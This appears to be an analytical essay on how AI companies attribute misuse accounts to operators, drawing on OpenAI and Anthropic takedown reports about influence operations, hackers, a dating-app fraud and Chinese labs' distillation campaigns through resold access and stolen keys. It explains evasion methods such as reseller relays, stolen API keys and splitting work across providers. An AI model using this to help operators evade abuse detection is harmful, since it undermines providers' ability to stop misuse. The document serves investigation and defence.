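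Six X accounts each posted a different tweet from the same unpublished batch in a ChatGPT conversation. One matching tweet could be a copy, but six are very hard to explain unless the accounts had a common source. An analyst at X who searched for duplicate posts would have found none, because no two of the accounts posted the same text. OpenAI could see a link that X could not, because the six texts appeared together only in the ChatGPT conversation.

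Accounts that share a source may still have different operators, though. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached the accounts, which sometimes also posted material that its models had not written. The owner of an account with 600,000 followers may accept posts from Rybar for money or out of sympathy.

In another February case, "Trolling Stone", some users generated articles about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader in custody in Argentina, and others generated comments about those articles for the same campaign. The users were in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere. A Russian-speaking user edited one article on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Comments from the operation then cited it. Facebook's records showed that the operation's Pages had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan,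 which is consistent with where OpenAI thought the ChatGPT users were. One user also asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be meant for a colleague in Pakistan.

A search for similar accounts could easily miss this kind of link, because the users prompted in different languages and asked for different kinds of text. But one account's output repeatedly appeared in another's work. That is unlikely to happen by accident, especially when the article is not yet public, so it is good evidence that the users were working together, though not necessarily for the same employer. OpenAI connected the activity in Pakistan to an actor for hire.

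### Operators who reported to their bosses

Some users described the whole operation in their prompts. In a third February case, OpenAI banned an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of October 2025, the user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

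OpenAI could then search for details from this report and others like it:

- **A hashtag.** The status report claimed that the campaign had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, when many of the accounts posting about Takaichi had also been new. A YouTube channel used both this hashtag and a later one in more natural Japanese on versions of the same video.
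- **A pair of targets.** The user described attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", and on the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. One X account that used the hashtag in November had previously been active only in January, when it posted nine replies to a tweet in which Li quoted the group's research.
- **A website.** The user mentioned a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal information. The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied in 2024 to Spamouflage, an influence operation that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

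Anyone could have used the public hashtag, but it was rare, slightly unidiomatic and appeared when the status report suggested it would. Together with the other two details, it is strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the operation. None of the online content appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for matching outputs would have found nothing.

OpenAI was more cautious about the user's claim that the operation had spread fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account from that time that called itself Jie's funeral committee. The account was consistent with the user's claim, but OpenAI did not attribute it to any specific operation.

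Status reports also have a weakness as evidence, because employees may exaggerate to please their superiors. The user described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI could confirm only a small part of this, and the posts it found about Takaichi had almost no audience. Still, the status report's claim that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days provides a rare estimate of what the investigators had missed.

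Operators made the same mistake in October. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the Russian operation "Dark Clark" in Latin America and the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines", with a section on internal reporting for each. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian users mainly wanted help with reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. The reports described a research platform called the Social Research Center, which the operators apparently ran through an invented person named "Mia Clark". Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the reports provided information about campaigns that investigators had not previously attributed to Russia.

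The center also employed people in Latin America who, OpenAI concluded, "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the center published was these employees' own research. If one of them had used ChatGPT for that work, an analyst could have found a real link from Mia Clark to the employee's account, but the employee would still have been innocent of the deception.

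The reports also left some questions open about who was in charge. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) discusses a possible but unconfirmed connection to the organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin once ran and that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over.

Other cases also involved Li Ying. The other campaign in OpenAI's June report mainly attacked American data centres, but the users behind it also tried to generate insults against Li. OpenAI noted the similarity to its February case without claiming a common operator. Anthropic found a Chinese police unit monitoring Li's X account. Many parts of the Chinese government and their contractors will target a prominent critic, so a shared target is weak evidence of a common operator here.

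### Shared servers and shared methods

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains more technical links. One of the best connects about 70 fake local news sites to a single Claude account. All the sites shared one hosting deployment, and the operator had registered their domains from France over a ten-week period. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

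The hosting link is strong because one customer normally controls a deployment, whereas thousands of unrelated people can use the same VPN address. The dates and the matching articles also support the link. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier as an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that others can use to recognise the operation. Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the articles, and the common operator does not imply a common sponsor, because an agency may run sites for several clients.

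The dating-app case is larger but harder to assess. A China-based studio built more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude played most of the people users met. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people. These figures measure the size of the fraud, not the number of linked accounts, because one account can run thousands of personas.

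Anthropic could not have recognised the scheme from one conversation, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and no exchange showed the payments or the deception. The studio also divided the work among AI companies, so each provider saw only its own part. Claude handled the conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies for real people who worked on the apps, and a third model made profile pictures.

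Anthropic banned what it called a "fleet of throwaway organizations", along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly. It published only infrastructure that it believed the operator controlled: domains, a backend server, app packages and the address of a US proxy that carried the operation's requests. If only the studio used the proxy, accounts that connected through it very probably belonged to the studio. But Anthropic does not explain which of these traces linked the throwaway organisations. The studio also obtained much of its access through resellers, whose other customers could leave some of the same traces.

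In one hacking case, both infrastructure and method suggested that the same actor was responsible. GTG-50020, Anthropic's label for a Russian-speaking criminal actor, had attacked hotel-booking and financial companies before breaking into an AI vendor's test environment. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The actor repeated one successful method with small changes for each target. A second attacker would have needed both the same infrastructure and a similar method at about the same time. The link is strong if no one else used the servers, which Anthropic implies but does not demonstrate.

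The evidence for grouping the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates together is weaker, because Anthropic relied on their methods and aims. One French-speaking affiliate collected 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Another specialised in breaking into software suppliers to reach their customers. Anthropic says the affiliates shared a pattern of using stolen credentials, quickly stealing databases and then extorting victims.

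Many criminals follow that pattern. Anthropic warns that AI has spread advanced attack methods so widely that sophistication no longer reliably identifies an attacker. GTG-50020 also stole data, demanded payment and switched to its victims' AI keys, yet Anthropic says its hacking case studies were unconnected. So at least one operator outside the supposed ShinyHunters operation had several of the same habits. Similar methods and aims alone are weak grounds for treating the activity as one operation, though Anthropic may have better evidence that it has not published.

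Several smaller cases in the same report help to show what infrastructure can and cannot prove:

- In a Chinese operation that monitored public opinion, Anthropic used shared infrastructure to connect two groups of accounts. It had high confidence that one actor was behind both, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor for the government.
- In another Chinese case, two of three linked surveillance efforts used the same commercial VPN exit. That would be very weak evidence by itself. Anthropic described the users as an analyst, a police academic and a municipal bureau, which had a common mission but apparently not a common operator.
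- In a campaign for an exiled Iranian opposition group, the users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic connected them through a common AI agent platform, where every workspace followed the same playbook, and found that at least four of them worked for the group's official media.
- In a Russian drone project, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a team of freelancers. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work.

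The Iranian case shows that the lack of a technical match does not prove two accounts are unrelated. In the drone case, the accounts could be correctly linked even though most of them had not been used for weapons work, so a provider still has to decide whether to judge each account separately or the team as a whole.

### Leads from other organisations

Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate "No Bell", a campaign that placed articles about African politics under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. A tip from OpenAI about users returning to its platform led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. Anthropic's Central African Republic investigation started with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which also independently confirmed who was involved.

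Details published by one company can also help another understand an old case. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says Anthropic's reporting allowed it to link an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have made this connection from its own accounts alone. OpenAI does not disclose which detail matched, so outsiders cannot verify the link.

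### Comparing the cases

The table covers the main cases. "Not disclosed" means that the company did not explain how it found the first account.

| Case | Seed | Linking features disclosed | Stated confidence | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | ChatGPT accounts; discovery not disclosed | Matching text and images, reposts, quotes of one post | Second X network "likely" connected; image overlap "insufficient" | X suspended the quoting accounts, apparently independently |
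| Fish Food | ChatGPT accounts; discovery not disclosed | Six tweets from one batch on six X accounts | Text matches exact; route to the X accounts unconfirmed | None cited for the six accounts |
| Campaign against Takaichi | One ChatGPT account; discovery not disclosed | Hashtag, targets and website named in status reports | Online activity "closely resembled" the user's description | Meta's earlier attribution of Spamouflage |
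| Dark Clark | ChatGPT accounts | Internal reports and an invented persona | Operators apparently controlled the research center | Press accounts based on OpenAI's findings |
| Fake news sites | One Claude account, from investigations in the region | One hosting deployment, registration dates, matching articles | Traced to a named company; clients unconfirmed | None cited |
| Dating apps | Not disclosed | Servers, domains, app packages, employees' accounts | Published infrastructure assessed as the operator's | None cited |
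| GTG-50020 | Not disclosed | Same infrastructure and similar techniques | Stated as fact | None cited |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Not disclosed | Similar approaches and objectives | Affiliates "suspected"; common operation stated as fact | None cited for the merger |

The companies use words such as "likely" and "high confidence" without saying how often such judgements turn out to be right. They also hedge inconsistently. OpenAI hedged its claim that two networks on X were linked, even though the networks had interacted in public, while Anthropic stated the ShinyHunters merger as a finding and disclosed less evidence for it.

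Outside confirmation usually concerns the operation rather than the links between its accounts. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers connected to the institute said the affiliation was false. Their statements support OpenAI's claim that the institute was deceptive, but they do not show whether the banned accounts all belonged to the same operator.

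### How far to trust takedown reports

The cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity. OpenAI has published operations with very different reach, placing "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest of six categories and the October campaigns in categories 4 and 5 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). This range doesn't make the sample representative, because an operation with little reach can still be newsworthy, particularly if it targets the company that caught it.

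Readers can learn from published cases that a linking feature sometimes works, but not how often. Suppose a company investigates 50 suspected clusters, gets 40 right and publishes the ten with the best evidence. All ten may be correct, so a reader would see no errors even though one investigation in five had gone wrong.

Like Meta's threat report, AI companies' takedown reports probably overrepresent careless operators. In one of Anthropic's cases, Iranian users hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Chinese and Russian users were about as careless when they asked ChatGPT to improve their internal reports.

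Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Linking activity by institution would therefore have captured mostly harmless work. This finding is more informative about innocent matches than any of the case studies, but it is not an error rate, because Anthropic was looking for research of every kind.

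Neither OpenAI's June report nor Anthropic's September report gives the number of accounts that investigators linked by mistake. Missed accounts are even harder to count. In its weapons cases, Anthropic says that banning every account it could link to the actor "shut down the whole operation", but it would not know about an account it had failed to link. In one of its biological cases, the operator was back within days.

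A provider could estimate how many of an operator's accounts it missed if it had a second, independent way to find them. Suppose pivoting finds 60 accounts, a partner identifies 40, and 30 appear in both sets. Pivoting found 30 of the partner's 40, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the operator's accounts, the total is about 80 (60 ÷ 0.75), and pivoting missed about 20. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same carelessly run accounts, and false links in either set would distort it further.

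Companies seldom say why they withhold a particular feature they used to link accounts. Anthropic says it omitted names and places from its biological cases because the people involved were working scientists, it did not claim that they intended harm, and identifying them could put them at risk. In the dating-app case, it sent some details to Apple and Google. Neither example explains why a provider would withhold the signals it uses to connect accounts on its own platform.

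The most likely reason companies don't publish the features they use to link accounts is that operators would change whatever had given them away. Facebook kept CopyCatch's limits secret, and the people behind the data-centre campaign in OpenAI's June report had studied Facebook's systems closely to keep their accounts active. Secrecy also protects customers' data and ongoing investigations. But these reasons apply much less to error rates. A company could publish how many links its reviewers rejected, or how many bans it reversed on appeal, without telling operators which features to change.

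## When does shared infrastructure point to the wrong actor?

Most links in the takedown reports rest on the assumption that each account has one operator and that the provider's records describe that operator. This assumption fails when access is resold. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so people there may turn to a reseller relay.

The customer sends a request to the relay, whose software forwards it through one of the relay's accounts and returns the answer the same way. The provider's registration, payment and network records therefore describe the relay. The customer supplies only the request, which includes the prompt, any files and any technical details the customer's software adds. An investigator who searches for other accounts with the same card or address will find more of the relay's accounts and may mistake them for the customer's.

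### Three patterns

Relays and stolen keys can mislead an investigator in three ways:

| Pattern | What the provider's records show | Effect on a pivot |
|---|---|---|
| One relay carries many customers | Strangers' requests under the same account, card and address | It connects people who have nothing to do with each other |
| One operator uses several relays | The operator's requests under accounts with nothing in common | It stops at the first relay and misses the rest |
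| A thief uses a stolen key | The thief's and the owner's requests in the same account | It leads to the victim |

Two requests from an ordinary account nearly always come from the same customer. Suppose 12 customers share a relay's account and each sends the same number of requests. Two requests picked at random then come from the same customer one time in 12, or about 8%. If one customer sends half the traffic and the other 11 split the rest evenly, the figure rises to about 27%. A shared account is normally among the best evidence of a common operator, but it is much weaker evidence behind a relay, where unrelated customers use the same account.

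When an operator uses several relays, pivoting on one of them misses some of the operator's requests and brings in other people's. Suppose an operator divides its requests evenly among four relays and makes up a tenth of the traffic on each. An investigator who finds one relay and collects everything on it gets a quarter of the operator's requests, and nine-tenths of the collection belongs to other people.

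### The relay behind a suspicious account

One account in Anthropic's September 2026 report appeared at first to be the work of a single customer. It had produced a grant application for a state-associated laboratory. The account was created shortly before it was used, with a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies, which are servers that hide where a connection comes from. A banned account farm, a business that creates accounts in bulk, had used the same proxies.

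The account was a reseller relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer produced the grant application in about an hour. An investigator could easily have mistakenly concluded that the laboratory was behind the account and perhaps the farm too.

The logins and the requests came from different people. Whoever logged in was managing the account for the relay, so the proxies were evidence only about the relay's operator, not about who wanted the grant application. Even the evidence about the operator is ambiguous, because the same people might run the relay and the farm, the relay might have bought its account from the farm, or both might rent proxies from the same supplier. How the account was created could help distinguish these explanations. If the farm made the account, its registration should resemble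 those of the farm's other accounts, whereas a shared proxy supplier would explain only the matching addresses.

The pivot still led from a banned business to another account that was breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic could ban the relay for unauthorised resale without knowing any of its customers. It would have been a mistake to attribute the other customers' conversations, or the farm's other accounts, to the laboratory.

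The number of messages was a clue that more than one person was involved. For example, 30,000 messages in five days would be one every 14 seconds, day and night, which is faster than one person could type them. But a single customer's AI agents could send them that fast, so an investigator would also have to check whether the messages concerned unrelated projects. Anthropic does not explain how it counted the customers.

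### Stolen keys

According to Anthropic, a thief who steals a company's API key can sell it, use computing that the company pays for, and avoid detection because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for only some of their attacks, but another attacker used stolen keys for an entire campaign.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The attacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. For a month, the attacker sent all of the campaign's requests to Claude through keys that Anthropic's customers had accidentally exposed, so the requests were mixed with the customers' own traffic.

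Because the keys belonged to different customers, grouping this activity by account would have split the campaign into several small clusters and attributed each one to an innocent customer. Registration and payment details are usually good features for linking activity, but here they identified only victims.

The attacker's work was better evidence of who was responsible. The attacker pursued one set of targets with custom tools, including a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement in stolen data. Requests about the same unpublished tool under two companies' keys would be strong evidence of a common author. Anthropic also published the addresses from which the attacker connected. A thief's address can be more useful than a relay's because a key's owner normally connects from somewhere else, so an unfamiliar server stands out.

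A stolen account also has a history from before the theft, so the provider can compare new requests with the owner's usual addresses, hours, software and subjects. A sudden change may only mean that the owner has hired a contractor or started a new project. The provider can ask the owner, who has good reason to help, unlike a relay's operator, who has good reason not to.

Stolen keys also end up in relays. Anthropic describes brokers who sell them to fraudulent resellers, which use each key until its allowance runs out. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. An investigator who traced misuse at one of those resellers could therefore reach the account of a customer who had only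 wanted a discount. The customer's dealings with GTG-50021 would make them look guiltier than they were.

### The February 2026 accusations

Relays matter most in cases of illicit distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes illicit when a company covertly collects answers from a competitor's model at scale without permission.

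Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence specific to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
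| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

For the campaigns in general, Anthropic also cites matching IP addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

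If access may have been resold, some of the evidence in the table is stronger than the rest. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing show that someone managed the DeepSeek accounts together, but a relay would produce both by paying for its accounts and spreading customers' requests across them. The metadata that led to named researchers is much better evidence against the laboratory, if it came from the customer's side of the relay. Anthropic does not say what the metadata contained, so outsiders can't judge how easily a stranger could have produced the same match.

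In Moonshot's campaign, one operator used several routes to a model. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. The request metadata provided a link that was missing from the account records.

In MiniMax's case, Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, and nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This would be weak evidence by itself, because many honest customers also switch quickly to a new model. The match with MiniMax's product plans is somewhat stronger evidence, although rival laboratories often work on similar products at similar times.

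One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts are included in its total of 24,000. If most of them are, the total mainly counts a reseller's accounts and is weak evidence of how many any laboratory controlled. The count of exchanges could still be accurate, but only if Anthropic separated the laboratories' requests from those of other customers.

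### Shared pools and unwitting users

Anthropic's September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including the original three. Anthropic calls Alibaba's the largest it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A single developer's coding agent could plausibly produce that many, one every 100 seconds, so the campaign's scale became obvious only when someone added the accounts together.

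Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

An investigator who started from one of DeepSeek's requests and collected everything in the pool would have mistaken three competing companies for one operation. Anthropic concluded that they were using the same proxy services. Timing would not have separated them reliably either. When a provider bans a proxy service's accounts, all of the service's customers have to move at the same time, so a sudden shift from one pool to another doesn't show that a single customer was behind the traffic.

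Anthropic had a better way to pick out some of Alibaba's requests. Alibaba's system added a fixed prompt to each one, with instructions to write out the reasoning in a set format before answering. Alibaba also used Claude to develop internal infrastructure for its own models. Outsiders probably wouldn't have access to that work, so it could have helped identify Alibaba, but Anthropic does not say whether it did.

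The reported size of the campaign also depends on when Anthropic counted. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had sent US senators a letter about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September total covers a partly different period. Alibaba may have sent far more requests over the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more traffic to it after the letter, and readers can't tell how much each contributed.

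Moonshot's customers sent requests to its Kimi models, but Moonshot secretly forwarded some of them to Claude through a proxy network and showed the customers Claude's answers. It also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

Each kind of evidence in this traffic pointed to a different party:

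- **Location.** Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, which was true of neither Moonshot nor the customers whom Anthropic describes.
- **Account records.** These described the proxy network that held the accounts.
- **Prompts.** These described Moonshot's customers. One, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person.

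The Chinese military user behind the surveillance prompts thought they were using Kimi, and Moonshot had decided to involve Claude. An investigator who relied on those prompts might have reported that the user had got around Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same as Moonshot with selected customers, including an IT worker handling data from a Russian defense agency.

These cases weaken an inference that worked well in OpenAI's investigations, where users revealed details of their own operations in the internal reports they wrote. Those details can still identify the person who wrote a request, but that person may not know which model received it.

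Xiaomi's campaign could have misled an investigator in a similar way. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts, and the requests contained the personal details of hundreds of its users. A search for those people's names would have made them look like Claude users, but unlike Moonshot, Xiaomi does not seem to have shown its customers Claude's answers.

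### When the laboratory buys transcripts or owns the relay

Some relays save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. The accounts behind those conversations would lead an investigator to the relay and its customers, but not to SenseTime, which only bought the transcripts afterwards. SenseTime was easier to connect to the training itself, because it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

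Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the relationship. An investigator who assumed that every relay was a neutral intermediary would have traced the activity to the proxy service and missed the laboratory behind it.

Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect training data, partly because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own or any other Chinese models. A simpler explanation for this selection is that a relay makes money from models its customers can't easily buy elsewhere, and Chinese models are readily available in China. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but Anthropic does not disclose how it established that MiniMax owned the shell company.

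### Replies and the US advisory

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly or to press enquiries when TechInformed reported the accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's *Global Times* reported on the June letter. That report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology.

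The Chinese government replied more fully in an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026. The US think tank CSET translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. According to CSET's summary, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

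Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 9 September the ministry called new US accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry also said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. In response to Anthropic's September report, China's foreign ministry said it opposed distortions of fact and smears, according to Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

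These replies mostly concern whether distillation is wrong and what motivates the accusers. They do not offer another explanation for the metadata that Anthropic says led to particular researchers. Anthropic has not published that metadata, so a laboratory that wanted to contest the link would have little to examine.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the US accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Anthropic's September report includes all of them except StepFun. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory does not name.

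The overlap supports Anthropic's attributions, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the campaigns the agencies describe targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, so the agencies may also have had evidence from other providers. Two providers separately tracing different traffic to the same laboratory would be much stronger evidence than two organisations repeating one provider's finding.

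### Telling a relay's customers apart

An investigator has to group requests instead of accounts to separate a relay's customers. Suppose a relay sends 100,000 requests through 50 accounts, and 8,000 of them contain the same unusual instructions. Those 8,000 may be spread over all 50 accounts, so comparing accounts would show 50 similar mixtures of requests. Comparing individual requests could separate the 8,000 from the rest.

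Several kinds of evidence can help with this:

- **Conversation history.** Software that uses a model API usually sends the earlier part of a conversation again with each new message. If a relay moves a customer from one account to another halfway through, the same private text appears under both.
- **Fixed instructions.** A customer's software may add the same text to every request, as Alibaba's did.
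- **Project details.** File names, internal code and lists of targets may recur across accounts, and outsiders would seldom know them.
- **Request metadata.** Technical details from the customer's software may survive the journey through the relay. Anthropic relied on request metadata for all three of its February attributions.

Each of these can also create false links. A relay may add its own standard instructions to everything it forwards, which would make unrelated senders look alike, as a popular client program does. Conversation history would normally be excellent evidence, but Xiaomi replayed other people's conversations, so the same text could appear in requests from two senders. Small customers may also send too few requests for a statistical test to pick them out.

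Zero data retention removes most of this evidence. One platform in Anthropic's report served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and it sent their requests through a service that kept no content. But its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts, and there they referred to the researchers as their customers. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knew about the platform's users from these conversations. If the developers had sent their own requests through the same service, Anthropic might have mistaken the researchers for one large user.

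### Why Anthropic looks for an organisation

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy activity to a specific organisation instead of banning accounts one by one, because it can then act more effectively against the whole organisation. The accounts in a pool are interchangeable, and a list of them mainly describes the relay. Once Anthropic knows Alibaba is a customer of the relay, it can look for Alibaba's fixed prompt in every other pool, including pools that share no card or address with the first.

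When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign or another unauthorised use, it blocks them and bans the accounts, sometimes before it has identified the organisation behind them. General checks for account abuse also often catch accounts from Chinese proxy networks, such as those the dating-app studio used. Identifying the organisation matters most for finding its remaining accounts and deciding whom to hold responsible.

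A mistake can do more harm when Anthropic attributes a relay's whole traffic to one company than when it wrongly links one account to a laboratory, which harms one customer. If it picks the wrong company, Anthropic may act against every account connected with that company and publicly accuse the company of something another of the relay's customers did.

Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes it harder for relays that registered under false names to keep their accounts. It does little about stolen keys, because the rightful owner can pass the check and the thief can keep using the key until someone cancels it.

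## Can prompt templates and writing style show that accounts share an operator?

When a relay or a stolen key makes account records misleading, the text of the requests may be the best evidence left. Two accounts may send identical prompts or variations on one template, which shows that they share text, or they may have the same writing habits, which suggests that they share a writer. Neither settles whether they share an operator, because one operator may employ ten writers and thousands of people may use the same template.

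### Measuring copied text

Software can find exact copies of a prompt by hashing. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, called a hash, and the same text always produces the same hash. A provider can therefore look up a suspicious prompt among billions of others without comparing them word by word. But changing a single comma produces a different hash, so this method misses even lightly edited copies.

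An analyst can find near-copies by breaking each prompt into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and computing the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of sequences that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

The prompt "Write a short friendly reply that praises the new port" has ten words and therefore eight three-word sequences. The table compares it with three edited versions.

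| Edited version | Sequences in both | Sequences in either | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short friendly reply that praises the new railway | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Write a short angry reply that praises the new port | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Compose a brief, warm answer praising the new port | 1 | 14 | 0.07 |

Changing the last word affects one sequence, but changing a word in the middle affects three. The full rewording means almost the same as the original but scores close to zero.

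The measure can also miss a template that makes up only part of a prompt. Suppose an operator puts the same 300 words of instructions before two different 3,000-word documents. Each prompt has 3,298 three-word sequences, but the two share 298, so their similarity is 298 ÷ 6,298, or about 0.05. If the analyst instead calculates how much of the template appears in each prompt, the result is 100%.

### When a shared template is strong evidence

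A long, unusual prompt is one of the best features a provider can use to link accounts. Two strangers might both type "summarise this article", but they would not independently write the same 300 words with the same invented labels and spelling mistake. One must have copied the other, or both used a common source. The analyst's main job is to find out whether such a source exists.

Prompt text can come from many public sources, including prompt libraries and the instructions that coding tools and agent frameworks add to every request. Such text can be distinctive enough to identify the tool. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek picked out customers who used coding programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode by checking their requests for particular strings. Even text that only a hacker would send may come from many hackers if it belongs to a public attack framework such as PentAGI.

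Text that a popular tool adds to prompts can also make strangers' prompts look nearly identical. Suppose two people use a coding tool that adds 2,000 words of instructions, and each types 50 words of their own. Their prompts have a similarity of about 0.95, even though the words they typed have nothing in common. An analyst should therefore remove the tool's text before comparing prompts. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, did this with a collection of real coding conversations.

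They also searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, for conversations from different users that began or ended with the same 50 characters. Most of these came from bots. The researchers told users apart by network address and browser details, so such matches could have come from one operator who kept changing address or from many people running the same program.

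After removing the public text, the analyst can count how many other accounts use what remains and check whether anyone has published it. Alibaba's fixed prompt might have passed this test, though Anthropic does not say that it linked the accounts this way. Private templates can still spread when a contractor changes clients or someone sells a working setup. Accounts that do share an operator may also be doing nothing harmful. Khilar gives the example of a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts.

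### Recognising a writer

Authorship analysis looks for writing habits that persist when the topic changes. The method in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) compares vocabulary, grammar, readability, meaning and general style. Other systems learn an authorship embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author get similar numbers.

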